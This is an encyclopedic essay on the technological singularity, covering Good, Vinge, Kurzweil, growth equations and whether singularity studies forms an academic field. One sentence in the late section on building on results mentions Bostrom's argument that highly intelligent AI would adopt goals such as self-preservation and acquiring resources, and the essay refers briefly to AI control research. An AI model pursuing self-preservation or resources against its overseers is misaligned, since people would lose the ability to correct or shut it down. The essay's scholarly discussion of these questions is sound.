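# Singularity studies: what the field covers, and whether its scenarios predict anything

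## What is meant by a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothesised turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast or so deep that ordinary expectations about the future fail. The intelligence might belong to a machine or to a human mind amplified by technology. Most versions concern artificial intelligence (AI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, although writers draw that line in different places. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) used the phrase "singularity studies" for research on the subject.

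The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. A mathematical function has a singularity where it has no defined value, often because the value grows without limit nearby, as 1/x does near x = 0. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary that no light from inside can cross, so nobody outside can observe what happens within. According to Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, writers on technology had the black hole in mind more than the function. Only a few versions of the technological singularity require something to become infinite, though readers who know the mathematical sense tend to assume that they all do.

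### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

*John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) is the usual starting point. In this obituary of the mathematician, who helped to found game theory and computing, his friend Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, and it is unclear which of them chose the word "singularity". (In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. It is not known whether Ulam had that meaning in mind.) The remark comes after a description of von Neumann's worry that people might one day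 stop valuing abstract science. It includes no thinking machines and no mechanism other than acceleration itself.

The idea that progress accelerates was already old. Eden and colleagues relate that the American writer Henry Adams proposed a formula for it in 1904, using coal consumption as his measure of progress, and in 1909 drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line. But this tradition lacked a reason why machines in particular should take over the work of progress.

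In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good meant this as more than a warning, since the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

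Good's argument gives a reason to expect better designers to build better machines, but no reason to expect each improvement to be as large as the last or to arrive as soon. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the machines would keep improving forever but never pass a fixed ceiling. An intelligence explosion therefore requires a further premise about the returns to each round of design, and much of the later literature is about whether that premise is true.

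Writers now call the loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between loops in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while the production loop has to wait for new factories. The explosion could be quick if better software alone were enough to keep progress accelerating, but it would depend on slower physical processes if it also needed better chips and more factories.

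Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He took the word from Ulam and the mechanism from Good, but he thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of superhuman intelligence. Without it, in his view, accelerating technology would only bring more riches than anyone could properly absorb.

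Vinge based his case for rapid progress on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting creatures live or die with it, which takes generations. People can imagine what would happen if they did this or that, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people roughly as much as people differ from other animals, and that they might create still more intelligent minds over still shorter periods. Vinge expected this within thirty years. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

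Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers supposed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. People would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware performance would level off. The result would be some very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. The argument for a singularity therefore depends on automating design, because faster hardware does not close Good's loop unless machines take over the work of improving machines.

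The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the subject in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed. Kurzweil's singularity is a period rather than an event, and he argues for it from a general historical pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg describes the law, drawing on an earlier essay, an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its speed and cost-effectiveness improve exponentially. Success then attracts more resources, and the rate of growth itself begins to increase. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, as the shrinking of transistors must, but Kurzweil expects another method to replace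 it and continue the trend.

Good and Vinge expect the nature of progress to change once machines more intelligent than humans do the designing. Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligence to be one product of a trend much older than computers. He therefore needs evidence from the history of technology that the trend is real and that a new method will always turn up in time to continue it. Good's argument depends instead on how much machines can improve on each other's designs, which historical data on transistors cannot settle.

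### Three schools, nine meanings

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several different arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained about this in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and sorted the arguments into three schools. He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a much more ambitious "strong claim".

The school of accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change in the future as they have lived through in the past. It argues that this expectation is too low because new technology speeds up the development of more technology. In its strong form, the school holds that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

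Yudkowsky cites Vinge as an example of the event horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains produced every human achievement so far, and that a future in which technology improves on those brains will differ in kind from the present. The strong claim adds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart. For example, predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would require playing chess at its level. On this view, the future after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable.

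Yudkowsky places himself with Good in the intelligence explosion school. In this view, intelligence produces technology, which can in turn raise intelligence. The strong claim is that this feedback works like a nuclear chain reaction: if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence rises steeply until it reaches physical limits.

The core claims are compatible, but the strong claims conflict. Someone can believe that technology builds on itself, that it will one day improve on the human brain, and that the improved minds will speed it up further. To show the conflict between the strong claims, Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to get a figure for 2099. The event horizon school rules out the forecast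 because it requires guessing what superhuman minds will do. The intelligence explosion school expects the figure to be too low, because those minds would work at the speed of transistors and the old curve would no longer hold. These two objections also conflict with each other. The intelligence explosion school predicts a rapid rise to the limits of physics after superhuman intelligence appears, and a strict believer in the event horizon cannot make such a prediction.

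Of these strong claims, total unpredictability looks the weakest. A spectator who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat an ordinary player. One contributor to an online debate on Vinge's essay, collected as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, similarly argued that animals with very crude models of human behaviour survive among people, often at people's expense, because the models cover the aspects that matter to them. People might likewise draw simple conclusions about minds they could not fathom. Vinge would presumably reply with his essay's distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", which differs in quality. He doubted that a thousand years of thought by a dog at high speed would add up to one human insight. The event horizon is much more plausible for minds of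 the strong kind, but their difference in quality also leaves people with the least evidence about them.

Sandberg found three main groupings that match Yudkowsky's, but he counted nine meanings in all, so two people who expect "the singularity" may agree on very little. Besides accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, he lists technology that speeds up its own development, simply the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation (as when single cells gave way to multicellular animals), a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflexion point of an S-curve, and infinite progress in a finite time. Few people, if any, defend the last of these. The inflexion point differs from the rest because it is when growth starts to slow down. Sandberg adds that a singularity might be local, with one small group pulling ahead of everyone else,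 or global, and that it might unfold on the timescale of computers or of human history.

### What the accounts share

In 2012, Eden and colleagues identified two features that these varied accounts share, acceleration and discontinuity. They treated the two together as necessary and sufficient for a text to be about a technological singularity. Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Authors have proposed computations per second per dollar, economic output, the density of energy flow, and the shrinking gaps between milestones in evolution. Discontinuity means a break in human history, which some authors expect to last hours and others years. As an example of this break, Eden and colleagues suggest that IQ tests, which were designed for people, might no longer measure anything when the subject is superintelligent.

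Four years later, Amnon Eden's project revised the list in *The technological singularity definition* (2016), which names superintelligence as a third characteristic of all careful accounts that place the singularity by the middle of this century. Ulam's report of von Neumann meets the 2012 criteria, as does the work of Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who in 1970 described an accelerating shift to a knowledge-based society. Neither meets the 2016 criteria, because neither involves minds greater than human ones. The narrower definition is closer to what most people now mean by the term.

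The philosopher David Thorstad builds on the older formula in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. On his reading, a singularity hypothesis consists of a specified quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity has to be specified because growth in one quantity doesn't establish growth in another. Chip speeds can rise for decades while economic output grows at its usual pace, and neither is the same as intelligence, which has no agreed scale that extends beyond human beings.

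Eden and colleagues also distinguish two scenarios by whose intelligence grows. In a singularity of artificial intelligence, software minds enter Good's cycle of self-improvement and overtake humanity. In a posthuman singularity, people use technology to amplify their own minds and become, or give rise to, something greater. Some advocates of the posthuman route expect these successors to keep a biological core. Others expect whole-brain emulation, in which engineers copy the workings of a particular brain into a computer. An emulation would be software derived from a human mind, so the two scenarios partly overlap.

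Vinge had drawn much the same distinction, using the term intelligence amplification. Only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was a computer that reaches it by itself. Large networks might reach it together with their users, interfaces might bind a person so closely to a machine that the pair counted as superhuman, and biologists might improve the brain directly. He thought amplification would probably be easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind and engineers would only have to add to it. He had also hoped it would be clearly safer, but ended up unsure. Good's feedback loop applies here too, since people with better brain-computer interfaces could design the next generation of interfaces. The event horizon looks different, however, because amplified people might understand the future they are making even if unamplified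 people cannot.

### The mathematics of runaway growth

A single equation separates most of the growth patterns that singularity writers have in mind. Let x stand for the quantity that is supposed to accelerate, such as technological knowledge, and let its growth depend on how much of it there already is:

dx/dt = k x^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which x is growing. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly growth depends on the current size of x. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage rate of growth, k x^(p−1). As x rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays the same if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

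If x = 1 at the start and k = 0.05 a year, growth begins at 5 per cent a year whatever the exponent p. After t years, x is (1 + 0.025t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.05t) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.05t) for p = 2.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The middle column shows exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate and a fixed doubling time (here about 14 years). The value stays finite at every date. The right-hand column shows hyperbolic growth. Its first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, and the next two and a half. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into twenty years, so the value grows without limit as the twenty-year mark approaches, which mathematicians call a singularity.

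Any exponent p above 1 makes the curve reach infinity in a finite time, 1/(k(p − 1)). This takes 40 years with p = 1.5 and 200 years with p = 1.1. After twenty years, the curve for p = 1.1 has reached only 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the pure exponential, which stays finite at every date. It would therefore be hard to distinguish the two curves from a short run of imperfect data.

Logistic growth, which produces an S-curve, follows a different equation, dx/dt = r x (K − x), where K is a ceiling on x. While x is small, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so early data cannot rule out logistic growth either. As x nears K, (K − x) shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

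The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the equations that Vinge's account lacked, and Sandberg reproduces them. Moravec supposed that computer speed rises exponentially with the stock of knowledge. If a fixed number of people working without computers add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, under the same assumption about hardware, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec thought it far too generous to assume that speed rises exponentially with knowledge, but he found that various weaker assumptions still led to a singularity.

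Kurzweil's growth curves rise extremely fast but stay finite at every date. In his simplest model, knowledge grows in proportion to the pace of technology, which is itself proportional to knowledge. The growth rate is therefore proportional to knowledge raised to the power p = 1. He then adds computing resources that grow exponentially, which produces double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil said he found an exponent above 1 hard to justify on theoretical grounds. He preferred to let knowledge grow in proportion to its size times the logarithm of its size, which also gives a double exponential. Sandberg shows that squaring the logarithm is enough to make knowledge reach infinity at a finite date.

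Kurzweil's exponential curves contain no mathematical singularity, and no date on them is special because of their shape. The point where an exponential seems to take off depends on the scale of the graph's axes. Placing a rupture in history at some point on such a curve therefore requires a judgement from outside the mathematics about how much accumulated change human life can absorb before it becomes something else.

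Hyperbolic curves reach infinity at a finite date, but nobody expects real knowledge to become infinite. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen treated this as a reason to reject any exponent above 1. Sandberg disagrees, pointing out that theories of gravity also produce infinities, and that physicists read them as marking the limits of the theory without discarding it. A growth equation may describe the past and the near future well and fail only close to the critical date, when some factor it leaves out becomes important. That is a fair defence of the equation, but it means that the date at which the formula reaches infinity is only a time by which the present pattern of growth must have ended. The equation doesn't show whether a transformed world or an ordinary slowdown comes next.

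## Is singularity studies an academic field?

When Sandberg wrote of "singularity studies" in 2009, the phrase covered a scattered literature with no journal, department or degree course. Vinge, Good and Kurzweil had all come to the subject from other work. Over the next decade, academics organised conference tracks and edited essay collections on it, and a university institute and a society in Japan put "singularity" in their names. The subject now has a recognisable literature, but it is harder to show that it is a field, because few of these efforts led to anything permanent and nearly everyone who took part already belonged to another discipline.

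### The Singularity Institute and Singularity University

The first organisation to use the name worked outside universities. Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit, in 2000. They originally wanted to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think such an AI would be dangerous unless its designers took great care over its goals, and the institute began working on how to make one safe. The public knew it mainly for the Singularity Summits, yearly conferences that began at Stanford University in May 2006 and continued until 2012. Invited speakers addressed a mixed audience of researchers, investors and enthusiasts. The Summits made the idea much better known, but they did not work like academic conferences, where referees select the papers and the proceedings become part of a literature.

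The institute sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University at the end of 2012, and early in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Despite its name, Singularity University does not grant degrees. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008, with support from NASA, Google and others, and its best-known course was a ten-week Graduate Studies Program. It now sells a five-day programme for executives, a three-day course on biotechnology and custom courses for companies. The company tells its customers that Kurzweil "did the math" and found that the next hundred years will bring twenty thousand years' worth of technological change. It uses this figure to persuade managers to take its courses on keeping up with exponential technology. A researcher would treat the figure as a claim to test, and would first ask what a year's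 worth of change is.

### Conference tracks, books and special issues

The attempt to make the singularity an academic subject began in Europe, with the computer scientist Amnon Eden and several philosophers. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) recalls that by 2009 accounts of the singularity differed so much that he and his colleagues could not work out what its critics were attacking. They therefore organised a track called "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies" at the European conference on computing and philosophy, in Barcelona in July 2009 and in Munich in October 2010.

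Speakers from the Singularity Institute, Dartmouth College and elsewhere discussed how to apply probabilistic risk assessment to singularity arguments. They also compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War to judge how plausible it was. According to Eden, no participant argued that people should ignore the risks of AI. That may reflect who attends such a track more than the strength of the case for taking those risks seriously. The organisers mainly concluded that the issues needed clarifying and that a proper debate on the merits of singularity hypotheses had not yet taken place.

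In 2010 Eden and three co-editors called for essays from experts with opposing views. They published them as *Singularity Hypotheses*, which carries a 2012 copyright date but came out in April 2013. Its twenty chapters are in four parts, covering artificial superintelligence, concerns about it, posthuman superintelligence, and scepticism. The editors also asked known critics to write short rebuttals, which they printed after the essays. This improved on earlier literature, in which advocates and critics had mostly addressed their own readers. Eden says the editors invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject. Even if he exaggerates, the research community must have been very small for one call for papers to cover it.

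David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, made an early use of the name in an endorsement that the publisher collected for the book. He called the volume a sign of "the impending birth" of a rigorous new field, "perhaps known as 'Singularity Studies'". This is weak evidence that a field was forming, because people write endorsements to recommend a book. Wood sounded less hopeful later, in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, where he wrote that the subject receives far less attention than it deserves and often meets with scorn.

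Philosophers had meanwhile started a more concentrated discussion. In 2010 David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In 2012 the journal published a symposium of more than twenty commentaries, followed by his reply. The commentators included the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The symposium looks more like ordinary scholarship than any other episode in this history, because Chalmers had stated his argument precisely enough for others to say which premise they rejected. But the journal then returned to its usual subject, consciousness.

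A special issue of the journal *Information*, with articles from 2017 to 2019, had a looser design. *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020) reprints the articles as a book. Robert Logan, a physicist, and Adriana Braga, a scholar of communication, opened the issue by arguing that computers will never be smarter than the people who create them. In their view, believers in the singularity mistake logic and computation for the whole of intelligence and leave out curiosity, emotion, intuition, humour and much else. They then asked other scholars to support or criticise this thesis. The replies ranged from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's "The Singularity May Be Near" to an essay on whether robots getting bored and inventing team sports would be a better test than the Turing test.

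In the materials and methods section that the journal required, Logan and Braga, the issue's editors, wrote that the essays are "based largely on each author's opinions" of human cognition and of progress in AI. They thought that only many years of research could settle whether a singularity is possible, and that the debate so far contained more wishful thinking than trustworthy data. They wrote, "No conclusion can be reached." That was probably a fair description of the essays in the issue, but it was too pessimistic as a general rule, because researchers can study parts of a question long before anyone can answer the whole of it. Economists, for example, can estimate how quickly research becomes harder without knowing whether machines will ever take it over.

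In 2020 Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire edited *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures*, a collection from a different tradition, Big History, which treats the past from the origin of the universe to the present as a single story. Writers in this tradition list the major turning points in the evolution of life and society, measure the shrinking intervals between them and fit a curve. Some of them interpret the date at which the curve would reach infinity as the point where the acceleration ends and growth starts to slow.

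The two lines of work had appeared together once before, in *Singularity Hypotheses*. In it, the physicist Eric Chaisson argued that one quantity, the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, could track the evolution of galaxies, living things and machines. As Eden explains, Chaisson accepted that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but he denied that its arrival would be a break in history. He thought it would matter no more on a cosmic scale than earlier increases in complexity. Chalmers's commentators and the Big Historians thus share the word "singularity" but hardly any evidence. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion and the dates behind Korotayev's curves could each be wrong without affecting the other.

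### Japan

The word has been used more officially in Japan. In January 2015, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan ran a New Year feature on the singularity. The question in its title was whether only thirty years remained, a reference to Kurzweil's date of 2045. The feature opened with *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* (2014), followed by shorter opinion pieces by AI researchers, philosophers and science-fiction writers.

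Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University, who edited the feature, hoped to start a debate that he thought Japan was missing. In *編集にあたって* ("On Editing This Feature"), Tsukamoto (2015) wrote that governments and companies in Europe and America were putting large sums into the subject, while in Japan few people knew of it, it had almost no funding, and the government's long-term science plans left it out. He gave no figures, and the money he had in mind probably went to AI and neuroscience in general. Very little of it can have paid anyone to study the singularity. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, also linked research funding to the singularity in his endorsement of *Singularity Hypotheses*, where he called the book timely because a project to simulate the human brain had just won a billion euros.

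Another contributor to the feature, the Keio University computer scientist Hideyuki Tokuda, had interviewed Kurzweil for Japanese television. In *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* ("Points at Issue over the Singularity"), Tokuda (2015) took the growth curves fairly seriously but doubted that institutions would keep pace with them. Japanese traffic law, for example, only recognised vehicles, so a robot on a public road had to have brake lights and indicators. When Tokuda raised such worries, Kurzweil insisted that nothing would slow down, and after the interview he wrote "Accelerating" on a card for him.

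Tokuda also distinguished between two ways of studying the future. In forecasting, a researcher extends past trends forwards, as Kurzweil does. In backcasting, a group describes a society it would like to live in and then works backwards through the steps needed to reach it. He had used backcasting in a workshop about mobile technology in 2035, where teams worked backwards five years at a time through changes in technology, law, ethics and ways of life. Someone who forecasts a singularity can be wrong about the date, but a backcast does not predict anything, so people have to judge it by whether the goal is attractive and the steps are feasible. Much of the later Japanese work leans towards backcasting.

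Interest grew quickly outside the universities. Takuya Matsuda, a retired astrophysicist, had brought Kurzweil's forecast to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind* (2014), and went on to run a series of meetings called the Singularity Salon. His biography for a security conference, which accompanies his *The Singularity is Near*, lists the criticism of pseudoscience among his interests and describes him as president of Japan Skeptics. He nevertheless thought that a singularity might start in Japan in the 2020s. In September 2015 the Japanese edition of the magazine *WIRED* held a "Tokyo Singularity Summit" with the economy ministry as co-host. According to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), more than 600 people came, the largest audience the magazine had ever had in Japan.

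As discussion of the singularity grew, Osawa, Saito and colleagues (2018) complained in *多様な視点で見つめるシンギュラリティ* ("The Singularity Seen from Many Viewpoints") that people tended to argue vaguely or from a single viewpoint that suited their own position. The group of four, which included a games developer and a member of a company that promotes exponential technology, proposed a diagram on which researchers could place concepts from technology, industry and government and track how they move as society changes. They intended it as a shared method, but there is little sign that others adopted it.

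In April 2018 Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo opened a Singularity Institute. According to Arts Council Tokyo's *The Shape of Things to Come*, its founders believed that companies and laboratories were developing AI energetically while research on the laws and social systems it would need lagged far behind. They wanted to use the humanities and social sciences to close that gap. Its co-director Elin McCready compared present-day AI to a child whose character is still forming, and argued that the behaviour of a future self-aware AI depends on how people design AI now, so people need to decide what kind of society they want.

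Aoyama Gakuin University Singularity Institute's *The Shape of Things to Come* (2019) announced an exhibition of contemporary art and nine talks and workshops for the end of 2019. The topics included autonomy, creativity, digital maps, libraries and machine learning for beginners. According to the descriptions, only one event would discuss the singularity itself, with a law professor examining the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI from that angle. Apart from the name, this was a programme on AI and society of the kind that many universities were starting at the time.

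The Japan Society of Singularity Studies goes furthest in claiming the title of a field. Its president is Kento Sasano, an information scientist and entrepreneur born in 1994, who has posts at Okayama University and at one of Keio's research institutes. In September 2024 the society published the preface to a "Textbook of Singularity Studies" on the Japanese blogging platform note, and an introductory lesson followed in November. The declared aim is an integrated understanding of how social systems change as AI develops explosively, and of what this does to ideas about human beings, ethics and law. The society lists five main themes:

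- the ethics of AI
- the social implications of technologies
- the possibility of harmonious coexistence between humans and AI
- communication with AI
- the redesign of social systems

None of the five themes requires a singularity, and the list leaves out the intelligence explosion, the measurement of acceleration and the forecasting of dates. The society presents the subject as a way to design a desirable future, which resembles Tokuda's backcasting more than anything in Good or Kurzweil. The society's size and its standing among Japanese academics are unclear. It publishes its teaching material on a blog, whereas earlier Japanese work on the singularity mostly reached other researchers through two much older bodies, the Information Processing Society and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

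### Oxford, Stanford and Keio

The universities of Oxford, Stanford and Keio have all had centres that touched on the singularity or closely related matters, but none of those centres had singularity studies as its subject. The three universities are nevertheless often described as having set up dedicated programmes in the field.

The claim is closest to true of Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Sandberg worked at the institute, and its researchers wrote influential studies of superintelligence, whole-brain emulation and the timing of advanced AI. But the institute studied the long-term future of humanity and the risks that might end it, and a singularity was one of the possible futures it considered. Its work also covered engineered diseases, the ethics of human enhancement and how to act when moral theories disagree. Its AI governance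 group, which studied how governments and other institutions should steer the development of AI, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its members, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university said little publicly about the closure, so the faculty's reasons are harder to judge. Whatever they were, the closure shows how weakly the work was attached to the university. The institute depended on outside grants and fixed-term contracts, and it had no undergraduates whom the university would have had to keep teaching. Many of its former researchers continued the same work at charities, AI companies and other universities.

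Stanford's link to singularity studies may come from little more than renting out a hall for the first Singularity Summit. Tokuda cites the event as "The Singularity Summit at Stanford", which makes it sound like the university's own. The two best-known Stanford bodies that study the effects of AI are the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (begun in 2014) and the Institute for Human-Centered AI (opened in 2019). Their researchers work on employment, health care, law, policy and the general progress of AI.

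Keio has at least two relevant centres. The law professor Fumio Shimpo directs a laboratory that has studied the effects of AI and robots on society since July 2016, according to Keio University's *AI & Society Laboratory*. The AI researcher Satoshi Kurihara leads the more ambitious one. Keio University's *Center of Advanced Research for Human-AI Symbiosis Society (HASS)* describes his group's proposal to upgrade humanity to "Humanity 2.0" through symbiosis with the next generation of AI. This proposal comes close to the "posthuman" singularity that Eden and colleagues described, although the centre's description of itself does not contain the word "singularity". The centre's sixteen members include specialists in robotics, economics, epidemiology, sociology and constitutional law. One of them, Michita Imai, co-wrote the 2018 paper that criticised vague singularity debates. Keio originally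 gave the centre a term from April 2021 to March 2025. The university still had an entry for it in June 2026, in Keio University's *Center of Advanced Research for Human-AI Symbiosis Society (HASS)* (2026), so the centre may have continued past that term.

### How the subject measures up

Outsiders can check for several signs of an academic field, although there is no official test. Researchers in an established field usually have journals, paid posts and degree programs that train their successors. They share some methods, or at least agree on what would count as a good answer, and they build on earlier results. They also tend to call themselves by the field's name. A young field may show only some of these signs, so it matters whether it is gaining more of them.

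Singularity studies is poorly supplied with journals, posts and degrees. It has had special issues and symposia, but no established journal in which researchers on Good's intelligence explosion and on Korotayev's curves would both expect to publish. New papers still appear in journals with other specialities. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, lists two papers from 2025 on language models and superintelligence, one in *AI and Society* and the other in *Analysis and Metaphysics*. Posts have depended on temporary centres or private means, and Eden notes that his own research was self-funded. Singularity University offers no degrees, and no university seems to award one in singularity studies. The lack of degrees is probably the most damaging gap, because without its own students the subject has to recruit each new generation from other disciplines, and those recruits must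 satisfy examiners and employers who do not care about the subject.

Methods differ just as widely. Philosophers examine arguments premise by premise, Big Historians fit curves to dates, Japanese backcasters hold workshops, economists use growth models, and lawyers interpret statutes and cases. This variety doesn't by itself rule out an academic field, since many subjects with "studies" in their names are united by a topic and borrow their methods from several disciplines. But members of those subjects read one another's work because they sit on the same hiring committees and mark the same dissertations, while nothing obliges a Big Historian to read the philosophers.

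The evidence that the field builds on earlier results is mixed. Work on definitions has clearly advanced, from Yudkowsky's three schools to Thorstad's more exact formula. Some arguments have also moved between disciplines, and in one case computer scientists took up philosophical work from the 2010s a decade later. *大規模言語モデル* ("Large Language Models"), by Ishizaki and Sugiyama of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, describes a project investigating whether language models could amplify their own intelligence exponentially. It takes from Chalmers the conditions under which a method of making AI can be extended to make more intelligent AI, and from Bostrom the goals that a highly intelligent system would probably adopt, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. It then compares these with recent methods by which a model rewards or debugs its own output.

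Progress on the main question, whether to expect a singularity, has been much slower. In 2012 Eden and colleagues expected the rapid growth of singularity research to continue and perhaps accelerate. Four years later, after almost a decade of work on the subject, Eden concluded that the debate had "barely begun". In 2019 Logan and Braga reached no conclusion on the question.

Few researchers use the name for their own work. Eden's group called itself the Sapience Project and its subject "disruptive and intelligent computing". The Future of Humanity Institute and the Keio centres also chose other terms. The clearest exceptions are Sasano's society and the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, both Japanese. Yamakawa's *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024) sets out a programme on how people might live alongside superintelligence, and led to the announcement of a first workshop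 at a major American AI conference in March 2025.

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, could show whether a field is forming behind these scattered names. Nobody seems to have published such a study of singularity research as a whole, and it would be hard to do well. A search for "singularity" returns papers about black holes, differential equations and the positions in which a robot arm locks. A search for "singularity studies" misses Good, Vinge, Chalmers and almost everyone else. Even "technological singularity" would miss much of the relevant work. Logan and Braga collected eighteen articles in an issue devoted to the singularity, and only eight have the word in their titles. One or both editors wrote or co-wrote four of the eighteen. Citations would give better evidence than keywords. If philosophers, economists and lawyers who write about the singularity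 cited one another more than they cite colleagues in their own disciplines, that would be a good sign of a field. If they all cited Good and Kurzweil in the first paragraph and then turned to the literature of their own disciplines, that would suggest little more than a shared topic.

### Where the questions went

Much of the subject has moved to other fields. Eden ended his 2016 report with three open questions: whether people can control AI, whether artificial or posthuman superintelligence will come first, and whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. AI safety researchers now work on the question of control, studying how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to limit the damage if they do not. Researchers who build tests for AI systems have taken over the question of measurement, although they usually measure performance on particular tasks rather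 than intelligence itself. Only the question of which superintelligence will come first still belongs mainly to writers on the singularity.

Other topics also moved from singularity studies into established fields. Arms races, which speakers discussed in Barcelona and Munich, became a topic in AI governance. Economists who study whether AI could accelerate growth use standard growth models and publish in economics journals, where other economists referee their papers, though the titles may include the word "singularity". The Singularity Institute's change of name in 2013 was an early example of this shift.

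Researchers had good reasons to stop using the word "singularity", which had too many meanings and a bad reputation. Eden complains that films such as *The Terminator* taught the public to associate the singularity with malevolent robots, that critics then attacked the films' plots instead of the hypotheses, and that others dismissed the subject as the "rapture of the nerds". He also points out that the word referred to both an AI catastrophe and human transcendence. A researcher applying for a grant can write "advanced AI" instead without any disadvantage. Narrower terms also let researchers make progress on parts of the problem, such as how to control a powerful AI system, without first deciding whether a singularity is coming soon.

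The best argument for treating the remainder as a field is that this division of labour leaves a gap. Many AI safety researchers assume that very capable systems may arrive and ask how to handle them. Economists ask what automation would do to output. Neither group needs to examine the central claim of a singularity, that accelerating technology, superintelligence and a break in human history belong together. Someone has to check, for instance, whether an economist's "explosive growth" and a computer scientist's "recursive self-improvement" describe the same process, and the closest thing to such a check is the literature on definitions. Supporters can add that new fields often look disorderly at first, and that the Japanese society is only a few years old.

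The case against calling singularity studies an academic field is stronger at present. Checking whether several disciplines mean the same thing is useful, but a handful of philosophers can do it without a field of their own, and a handful of philosophers and computer scientists have done most of it so far. The parts of the subject that gained methods, money and students did so after separating from it. The work still done under that name in Japan largely overlaps with AI ethics and the study of AI and society, which already have journals and university posts. It is more accurate to call the singularity a topic that several disciplines share. The Japanese society's textbook could begin to change that if universities adopted it and researchers elsewhere started to respond to one another's work under the same name.

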